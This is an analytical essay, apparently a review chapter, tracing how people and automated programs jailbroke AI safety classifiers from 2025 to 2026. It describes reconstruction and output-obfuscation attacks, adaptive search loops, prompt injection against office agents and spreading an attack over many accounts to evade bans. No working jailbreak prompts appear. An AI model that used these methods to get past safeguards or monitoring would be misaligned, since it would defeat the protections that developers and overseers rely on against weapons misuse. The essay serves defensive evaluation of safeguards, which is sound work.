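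Even the two human tests are hard to compare. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random in both, on average once every 3,700 hours of work, the 4,720-hour private bounty would still have ended without one about 28% of the time (*e*^(−4,720/3,700)). One success is far too few to establish the true rate. Still, finding none in the bounty and one in the public contest is only weak evidence that the prototype was stronger.

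### How close the contest came to real misuse

Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. First, participants learned from the grader almost at once whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is slow and difficult. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered them, investigated those users and fixed any weakness it found.

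Both points are fair, and the instant grading matters most. It let participants improve their attacks step by step, whereas a real novice may never learn that a confident-sounding answer was wrong.

The demo also differed from real misuse in ways that may have made it harder. The contest lasted a week and required contestants to pass all eight questions, while a real adversary can keep going for months and may need only one answer. The prizes were also modest. Someone who expected to gain much more than $20,000 might have worked harder, and wouldn't have told Anthropic about the result.

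The contest also couldn't test whether Anthropic could pick out one dangerous user among millions of harmless ones, because everyone using the demo had come to attack it. Like bounty hunters, contestants had no reason to hide. Valen Tagliabue, the first to pass all eight levels, even spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026).

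Anthropic kept using invited attackers. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a program that ran until 18 May, and then moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). On 22 May 2025 it also began letting people report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they had come across on social media and public forums, so it could learn of attacks by people who had never applied to a bounty. Anthropic later changed the design, and *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that first screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activity.

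## 2025: people and algorithms against the same defences

Anthropic's paid attackers, automated prompts and public contestants had faced different systems, so the results couldn't show which was the better attacker. Two studies from 2025 had people and programs attack the same targets. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that people did better. The security company Dreadnode found that automation did better on Crucible, its practice site for attacking AI systems. Both leads are smaller than they first appear, and smaller than the gap between attacks that adapt to a defence and attacks that don't.

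### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They tested ten defences against prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
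| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Reminds the model what the user wants, or adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful replies | 95% or more |
| Extra training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
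| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

These headline figures come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. They also depend on the model being defended. With GPT-5 Mini, the attacks on the prompt injection defences succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

Scale AI tested Circuit Breakers in 2024 under the name RR, which allows a rough comparison with earlier attackers. Six automated attacks together broke it on 8% of requests, and people broke it on 52%. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained in 2025 succeeded on 100% of the requests they used from the same collection, HarmBench. Their attacker could use the model's probability of producing the harmful answer, which the people in 2024 didn't have. But two of the six earlier automated attacks could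 also use the model's internals, so access alone doesn't explain the rise from 8% to 100%. Much of the human lead in 2024 probably came from the weakness of the automated attacks.

The results for filters are weaker evidence about Anthropic's classifiers. Three of the four filters were small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each try. It could use the score to measure its progress even when the filter blocked it, which someone attacking a commercial service normally can't do. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

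### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attackers follow the adaptive loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, but they differ in who or what does each step.

The gradient attacker is the word-swapping search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence and still consider gradient methods unreliable for text.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training has five rounds to propose an attack, see the reply and a score, and try again. It runs 32 separate sessions for each task, and the researchers then train it on the scores. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked.

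The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and shows a few of them to a language model, which writes eight new versions at a time. Another model scores each result from 1 to 10. With only a yes or no, every failure would look the same, and the search would be little better than guessing. The search also keeps the best attack of each length and style, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

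Human attackers do all four steps themselves, and people also did some of the adapting for the programs. Nasr and colleagues designed the scores to suit each defence and gave the reinforcement learning attacker the part of the original paper that explained how the defence worked. On one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without being told how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full description of it.

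The researchers also checked the successes by hand, because the programs sometimes exploited the scoring. One program was supposed to make a model output a particular phrase, but it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The 2025 results therefore come from strong programs run by experts who knew what they were attacking. A developer who ran the same programs with less care might have found much less.

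### The contest between people and search

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, all of them prompt injections. In each challenge, an AI agent carried out an ordinary office task for a user. The contestant wrote text for the agent to come across during the task, trying to make the agent do something else, such as email a stranger. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned at the end whether the attack had worked. The organisers hid the names of the models and didn't tell contestants whether a defence was running.

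A successful attack earned 5,000 points, minus one point per token. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, and the overall winner received $8,000. Contestants therefore had good reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

This makes the share of successful submissions a poor measure of a defence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent in one task, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% succeeded with it. Contestants may have resubmitted more variations of winning attacks in the version with Spotlighting, which is a likelier explanation than the defence helping them.

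A better measure is whether anyone succeeded at all. Contestants beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that overlapped with ones the search had attacked. The search succeeded in 20 of those 29 (69%), and a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. The best contestant needed as few as 50 tries, while the search had up to 800 in each scenario.

However, this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Up to about 500 people attempted a scenario, and one success was enough. If 100 contestants each had a 5% chance of solving it, at least one would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100).

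Nasr and colleagues think repeating the search could also help significantly, because its results varied a lot from run to run, but they didn't try it. If its chance of success were the same in every scenario, three independent runs would raise its success rate from 69% to about 97% (1 − 0.31^3). The gain would be smaller if some scenarios were too hard for it, since more runs wouldn't help with those.

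Individual people performed much closer to the automated search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best solved 75%, one or two scenarios more than the search, and the other two solved fewer than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The search tried encodings, unusual formats, other languages and various disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. They don't report whether the contestants invented any, so we can't conclude that originality gave people their lead. Because no people attacked the two jailbreak defences, the comparison applies only to prompt injection.

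### Scripts and their authors on Crucible

Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 400 days of activity on Crucible, up to March 2025. In that time, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In many of these, the goal was to get a protected model to reveal a secret string. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send messages, and the site provided sample code.

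Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand. These figures count a challenge as solved no matter how many tries the user needed, and fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Automation was rare. Mulla and colleagues found it in 347 of roughly 6,600 combinations of a user and a challenge, or 5.2%. They sometimes call this figure a share of users and sometimes a share of attacks, but it seems to be a share of these combinations.

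The researchers had to infer who was using a program. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and any session with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. The labels therefore partly reflect persistence. Someone who gave up after five messages would normally count as a manual failure, and hardly anyone who stopped that early could count as an automated one.

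Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If every attempt had the same 1% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 8% of the time, and one of 472 attempts about 99% of the time. The actual gap in success rates was only 22 percentage points, so each manual attempt was probably much more likely to succeed than each automated one. Automation may have won mainly because programs can keep trying for longer. One session that the researchers classed as automated succeeded on its 614th attempt.

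Differences in the challenges people chose to automate don't seem to explain the overall gap. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard, which could also have distorted the result. But at the success rates the study gives for each challenge, users working by hand would have solved about 48% of the mix of challenges that the automated users attempted, almost exactly what they achieved on their own mix.

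Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models, and cares more about winning, than a typical visitor to the site. About 41% of all users never solved a challenge. Comparing the same users with and without automation would be the best check, but the study doesn't do this. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also attacked the same challenge by hand, and a solution found by hand would have counted as a success for automation.

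Mulla and colleagues also claim that people are faster on creative challenges, and report that successful manual attacks were about five times faster than automated ones at the median. This is weak evidence of human creativity because, as they acknowledge, people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. Their examples don't fit the creativity explanation well either. People were 6.7 times faster on one challenge that the study classes as systematic exploration, which is supposed to suit programs.

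People wrote or at least chose the programs used on Crucible, so the study mostly compares people who used tools with people who didn't. *AIRTBench* (2025) comes closer to comparing people with machines, because it had AI models attack Crucible challenges by themselves. On one challenge, 80% of people and 85% of the AI attempts succeeded. On another, in which the target could run commands on a computer, only 6% of people succeeded, but three models found a solution. On a third, 99 of 444 people succeeded, but none of the 11 models listed did.

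*AIRTBench* also reports that the models took minutes where people took days or weeks. The human times probably included meals, sleep and other breaks, since Mulla and colleagues measured solving time on Crucible from the first message to the successful one. The targets were also fairly weak, as many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2025. Success on them is therefore weak evidence about attacks on the best defences.

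### Attacks that a machine collected

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both finding new attacks and running known ones repeatedly. One AI agent in their system looks through recent research on jailbreaking, writes code for promising attacks, tests them and adds the successful ones to a library. It can also propose its own attacks by combining ideas from several papers. A second agent chooses attacks from the library, combines them and records what worked.

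Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. It succeeded on 82% with the full library, 78% with only the attacks the first agent had added, and 75% with only the attacks they call human. The last two results differ by about seven requests, which could easily be due to chance.

The labels are also misleading. One of the four entries in the "human" group is the 2023 method by Chao and colleagues, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks. The machine group includes attacks that people had already published, and Zhou and colleagues describe only two of its attacks as novel. So the test compares attacks that the researchers supplied at the start with attacks that the system later collected, adapted or invented, and no human attackers took part.

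One of the two novel attacks succeeded on 48% of requests alone. A single prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny succeeded on 63%. The best combination the system found joined Pliny's prompt to another attack the researchers had supplied, and succeeded on 83%.

The system was more useful for deciding which attacks to use. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 43% without a record of earlier results and 12% when it picked attacks at random. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 28%, while Pliny's prompt alone succeeded on 14% and the other automated methods on 5% at most. The system got considerably better results from human ideas than any one of those ideas achieved alone, but there is little sign that it could have succeeded without them.

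### Adapting mattered more than who adapted

The strongest result of 2025 came from comparing automated search with a fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues ran most of their prompt injection tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that comes with a standard attack template. They tried both the template and their search against four models, without an added defence and with each of seven defences. In all 32 combinations, the search's success rate was at least 47 percentage points higher.

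The template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. A developer who tested only with the template would have concluded that the model was immune to prompt injection.

Some of this gap also comes from volume, because the search could make up to 800 tries in each scenario. When it succeeded, though, the median number of tries was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a later benchmark paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li, also suggests that repeated tries matter. It tested automated attackers that could adapt over several rounds in 21 scenarios. The success rate was between 0% and 1% for the attackers' first messages alone.

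The evidence for a human lead is much weaker. It comes from 29 prompt injection scenarios with a single run of the search in each, and the lead nearly disappears when the search is compared with one person instead of the whole crowd. On Crucible, the users with programs did better. None of these studies had skilled people and a strong adaptive program attack the same classifier safeguard against misuse, so they don't show which would do better there. But they give developers who still rely on a fixed list of attacks a good reason to replace it with an attacker that adapts, whether a person or a program.

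## 2025 to January 2026: rebuilding the classifiers from what attackers found

Anthropic spent 2025 repairing the classifiers that contestants had beaten that February. Attackers tested new versions throughout the year, and Anthropic used their findings to change the design as well as the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors and Sharma among the co-authors, describes the weaknesses, the new design and the results of paid red-teaming on four successive systems.

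Anthropic estimated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. An attack that exposed a deeper fault might require a new architecture, which would take weeks to months.

One of the quick repairs uses automation but starts from a jailbreak that someone has already found. A language model writes many variations on that jailbreak, and the classifier trains on them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks but helps less against different ones.

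### Two ways past the first design

In the first design, no classifier checked the user's input and the model's output together. Sharma and colleagues describe two classes of attack that exploited this.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and asks the model to reassemble them. At the bakery, a customer might hide the words of a request for the lemon cake recipe in a long letter about the weather. The input classifier doesn't detect the request because it only appears once the model has put the pieces together.

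In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. If the user tells the chatbot to call flour "sand" and butter "clay", a recipe may look like advice on building a wall. A classifier that checks only the reply doesn't have the list of substitutions. An attacker can also disguise both the question and the answer.

These disguises tend to make the model's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, which is little better than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that do even less damage to the answers.

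### Testers with inside access

Sharma and colleagues don't say who found each weakness, but government testers probably found some of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking parts within a larger context, which closely matches the description of reconstruction attacks. They also found one that encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers missed. Anthropic says this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching that attack.

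Other findings needed smaller repairs. Attackers could get past early classifiers by adding false annotations to the text or by disguising it with ciphers and character substitutions. Anthropic patched the annotation weakness and improved its detection of disguised text.

These testers had help that real adversaries don't have. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release, details of the safeguards' design and a record of known vulnerabilities. It also provided versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so the testers could get an attack working without safeguards and then adapt it to progressively stronger ones. They could see the classifiers' scores too, which showed how close a failed attack had come to working.

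OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers could read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off parts of the defence so the testers could examine others separately, and stopped its system from banning their accounts.

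AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, fixing its enforcement of bans and training its classifiers further. AISI had found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve the system and measure its progress. Some of the weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Like the software fault in Anthropic's first bounty, these errors could make a defence fail even if its classifiers worked perfectly.

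OpenAI points out that its help let AISI find failures that would be much harder for a criminal to find. By the end of the most intensive testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably let it catch a real attacker while they were developing a jailbreak, and eventually ban them. This is plausible, but the company doesn't report a test with bans switched on, and a real attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

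People and AI attacked together in CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, though it concerned computer security and not misuse by the user. With help from ChatGPT Agent itself, the testers found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

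These accounts come from organisations that took part in the work and contain few measurements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mainly adds that the testers benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI's research led to concrete improvements but gives no figures.

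UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains the fortyfold rise in jailbreaking time between two unnamed systems. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first, but more than seven hours on the second, where they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI also says its jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the large losses that Anthropic measured aren't inevitable.

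This kind of testing also depends on whether the company gives access. In 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI could still find weaknesses later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

### A classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes the reply. Its input includes the customer's instructions, so it has the evidence that "sand" means flour. It can also catch reconstruction attacks after the reply has begun, because the reassembled pieces often resemble the ciphers it has been trained to block.

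Sharma and colleagues reused their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, without any special training. Any improvement therefore came from something other than training on the new attacks in this format. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking both sides of the conversation.

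The larger classifier increased the computation the safeguards required by 50%. To reduce this, the researchers tried a two-stage system in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

The final version uses an even cheaper first stage called a linear probe. As a language model writes, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations. The probe turns the activations at each token into a single score:

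*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

Training the probe was harder because each label described a whole exchange, while the probe had to give a score at every token. A recipe for poison might begin exactly like a recipe for soup. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score their shared opening as half suspicious, even though nothing in it is harmful.

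To deal with this, Sharma and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a block. They also weighted each position in proportion to *e* raised to its averaged score, which concentrated training on the passages that scored highest. The probe could then give the harmless opening a low score without much penalty.

The production system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which would mean blocking five in 10,000.

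Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals from the original classifiers, measured against the 0.38% rate of the early 2025 research version. The version of the old design that red-teamers later attacked had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the redesign. The reduction in compute overhead is clearer, since the production system's was 3.5% of the older version's.

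### Counting the successful attacks

The red-teamers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of the eight answered, where each of those answers scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
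|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0 in the bounty |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. Their rate of finds per hour was almost four times lower than for the old design, but it is based on a single find.

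At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 finds on average (198,000 × 13/695,000). If every query had the same small and independent chance of success, a new system no better than the old one would still do at least this well, with one find or none, in about 12% of tests (*e*^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7)). The old rate comes from only 13 finds, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability to about 15%.

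There is even less reason to think the production system is stronger than the two-stage system. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 finds on average, and would produce one or none about 48% of the time.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They received 59% of the queries but accounted for only 8 of the 21 finds. If the design made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would happen about 4.5% of the time.

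All these calculations assume that queries are independent, which they aren't. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that someone may develop over hundreds of queries, each a revision of the last. Participants testing the production system averaged about 114 queries per hour of work, or one every 32 seconds, so some were probably using scripts. A script that sends a thousand versions of one bad idea adds a thousand failed queries to the count but tests only one idea.

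Successes probably cluster too, because someone who finds one good attack may be able to turn it into another, and a few skilled people may find most of the attacks. Chance could therefore easily produce larger differences between systems than the calculations suggest.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, supplied sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Those changes could have made attackers more effective, or made the task easier or harder. Anthropic also lowered the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on six questions. It stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged people to send more queries for each idea and so lowered the rate.

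The attackers had gained experience as well. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that the May 2025 program began with people from the earlier bounty. Later systems may have faced better attackers, so the falling rate may understate how much the defenses improved.

The time needed to find an attack doesn't show a clear trend. By the red-teamers' own estimates, the four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the old design took 27 hours on average to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production system took 30.

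These results suggest that the newer designs are probably harder to break than the old one, but they don't establish a fourfold improvement. Anthropic also greatly reduced the cost. The production test found no universal jailbreak, but this is weak evidence because, at the old design's rate of four in 695,000 queries, a test of this size would find none about 32% of the time.

### What the bounty missed

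The two-stage system shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries and found none. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

They don't name the experts or say how long the work took, but they thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, for testing various versions of the classifiers.

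The bounty may have missed these jailbreaks because it paid too little for the work involved. In May 2025, Anthropic calculated that a top reward of $26,000 for a jailbreak that took a skilled person 50 hours would pay $520 an hour. If a better defence raised the time to 200 hours, even the later $35,000 prize would pay only $175 an hour, and only to people who succeeded. A company may therefore have to keep raising its rewards as its defences improve, or people will put less effort into the bounty even though weaknesses take longer to find.

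The experts may also have had better tools, more knowledge of the defence or more time. Without those details, we can't tell from their success how well a criminal would have done. Their success does suggest that a bounty's results depend on who takes part and under what terms.

The footnote also leaves out what the automated tools did, but Anthropic's account of the government testing gives an example of how people and programs can share the work. The testers built a system that improves an attack step by step. Anthropic says this system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

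If programs can do the slow work of refining attacks, human experts can spend more time looking for new ideas. A bounty that relies mostly on manual work is then a poor test of what a well-equipped attacker could do. But nobody has published a comparison of experts alone, the program alone and the two together on this system, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Human attacks as test data

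Anthropic also used old human attacks to choose between designs before running new bounties. Sharma and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, leaving out anyone whose attacks had been used to train the classifiers. In this test, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks through, nearly matching a classifier that needs much more compute. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

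These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the weights for the two scores using the same attacks they used for testing, though equal weights worked almost as well. They also counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply, even if some harmful text might already have reached the user.

The larger limitation is that the 7,000 exchanges are a static test set that nobody wrote to beat the new probe. Anthropic argues that the probe is harder to evade because a model's internal activity is harder to manipulate than its output. Only attackers facing the probe can test that claim, and the bounty on the production system let some of them do so.

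Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers need regular human red-teaming because relying on synthetic tests alone can produce a defence that fits only a limited set of cases. They list automated red-teaming as one future way to improve training data, though Anthropic had described such work as already under way in May 2025. In the January 2026 results, people still supplied the attacks used to judge the defence. The bounty's terms let Anthropic keep and reuse everything participants submit, so each bounty can provide test material for the next design.

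## February to May 2026: an automated attack succeeds against deployed classifiers

In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published these results, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that a program had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced the method, which also got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In both cases, the only feedback the program received from each attempt was whether the classifier had blocked it.

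### Why a yes or no had been too little

Earlier automated attackers needed feedback that a company doesn't reveal when it runs a classifier on its own servers. The gradient search of 2023 used a model's internal numbers, and the programs that beat published filters in 2025 used each filter's confidence score.

Without a score, every refusal looks the same, so a program attacking a strong classifier can't tell which of its attempts came closest to succeeding. UK AISI reports that trying random variations failed even against basic classifiers.

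The new method can detect when an attack has improved, even though its only feedback is whether each attempt was blocked or passed. UK AISI withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details of the method to make copying harder.

### What the program achieved, and with what help

UK AISI tested the jailbreaks on questions about biological misuse that the program hadn't used during its search. The scores below reflect whether answers contained specific technical details, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

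| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used in the search | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Running cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with better prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best of 50 tries at each question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with better prompting | 94.3% |

The program had a lot of human help. The researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with their assistance.

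People also supplied part of each jailbreak. To get past the main model's own refusals, the researchers used a basic jailbreak that people had found. The program attacked only the classifier, so "fully automated" describes only that part of the work. UK AISI says basic jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, which is plausible.

The researchers also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI acknowledges that so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. In OpenAI's case, the program beat one layer of a defence that also includes monitoring conversations and taking action against accounts.

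Both companies confirmed the result. Anthropic verified that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to succeed against its classifiers with so little feedback, and that the jailbreak would have qualified as universal in its bounty. OpenAI confirmed a narrower claim, that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. That last condition matters because AISI had already used automated attacks in its work on OpenAI's safeguards.

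### Which classifiers fell

UK AISI's announcement doesn't identify which version of Anthropic's classifiers the program attacked. It compares the result with the 3,700 hours that people spent on the February 2025 public demo, but Anthropic had replaced that design by 2026. The announcement alone therefore doesn't show that the newer classifiers were vulnerable.

In May, Anthropic's own researchers published better evidence in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran the attack against the company's deployed classifiers, then tried the resulting jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all protected by the classifiers. On each model, between 23 and 25 of the prompts (92% to 100%) got through.

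The jailbroken models also lost less than 5% of their usual accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Opus 4.6 lost 2% when the researchers let it reason for as long as it could. By contrast, attackers who had disguised their questions to beat the first classifiers often got wrong answers as a result.

These questions stood in for dangerous knowledge, so the study doesn't measure how much a jailbroken model would help someone make a weapon. Zhu and colleagues also describe the target as the exchange classifier, which is the second stage in Anthropic's January design. The first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. The study's description doesn't make clear whether the probe was included, so the test may not have checked Anthropic's earlier argument that a probe would be harder to fool.

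### $330 and thousands of hours

Bounties look like poor value compared with the cost of running an automated attack. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its public contest, which produced one clear universal jailbreak, while a program found another for about $330 in queries.

The program searched inefficiently, though, using 660,000 queries. In the later bounty on the old design, people used 695,000 queries to find four attacks that worked on all eight questions, or one attack per 174,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different questions and standards, and perhaps different classifiers. But it suggests that the program's attempts were less well chosen than people's, though they cost less.

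Few people could have done such a search by hand. Participants in Anthropic's most recent bounty sent about one query every 32 seconds. At that pace, 660,000 queries would take nearly 5,900 hours, or close to three years of full-time work. Even inventive people may be unable to find some weaknesses if they type their attacks by hand.

The $330 also excludes the cost of the research, which UK AISI doesn't report. Suppose four researchers worked for six months at $15,000 a month each. The first jailbreak would have cost $360,330. If the method worked on a hundred systems or updates, the average would fall to $3,930, and further uses would bring it closer to $330.

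The cost of the attack depends on who runs it. UK AISI has already done the research, so another search would cost it almost nothing, and the same would be true of a developer that wanted to test each new classifier. A criminal starting from the published description would first have to pay for weeks or months of expert work. UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer queries, and the attack is not evidence that the classifiers fail against them.

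Bounties already paid poorly for slow work, and they paid even worse for inventing a method. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 would have covered about a tenth of the hypothetical cost of this research.

### What human failure had been worth

In January, *Constitutional Classifiers++* had cited more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a full universal jailbreak as evidence of strong protection. But the red-teamers hadn't tried everything that would work. Their months of failure showed the limits of one group of people, which readers could easily have mistaken for the limits of any attacker.

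The overstatement was worst for the newest classifiers, because people had at least found universal jailbreaks for the earlier designs.

The attack still depended on people for its idea. AISI's researchers worked out why earlier programs had failed and invented a way around the problem. The program then did the repetitive work, running several hundred thousand repetitions that would have been too tedious for a person.

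### The defence that the test left out

UK AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop the attack, because the method isn't a single trick that a developer can patch. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the full paper, explains that the attack is hard to catch in any one exchange, but the search sets off many flags.

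For example, if the classifier had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented, and a stricter company could make the search even harder.

However, attackers do open many accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers, cites reports of attackers using multiple accounts from different locations. It concludes that defences of this kind probably detect such campaigns only in hindsight currently. A universal jailbreak only has to work until someone has used it, so a ban a week later may not help.

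Anthropic and OpenAI both developed specific countermeasures before UK AISI published, but it doesn't describe them or report their results. The high evasion rates that Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured in May don't show that the countermeasures failed, because they scored one exchange at a time. A countermeasure that monitors accounts would not have affected the scores.

### Anthropic builds its own attacker

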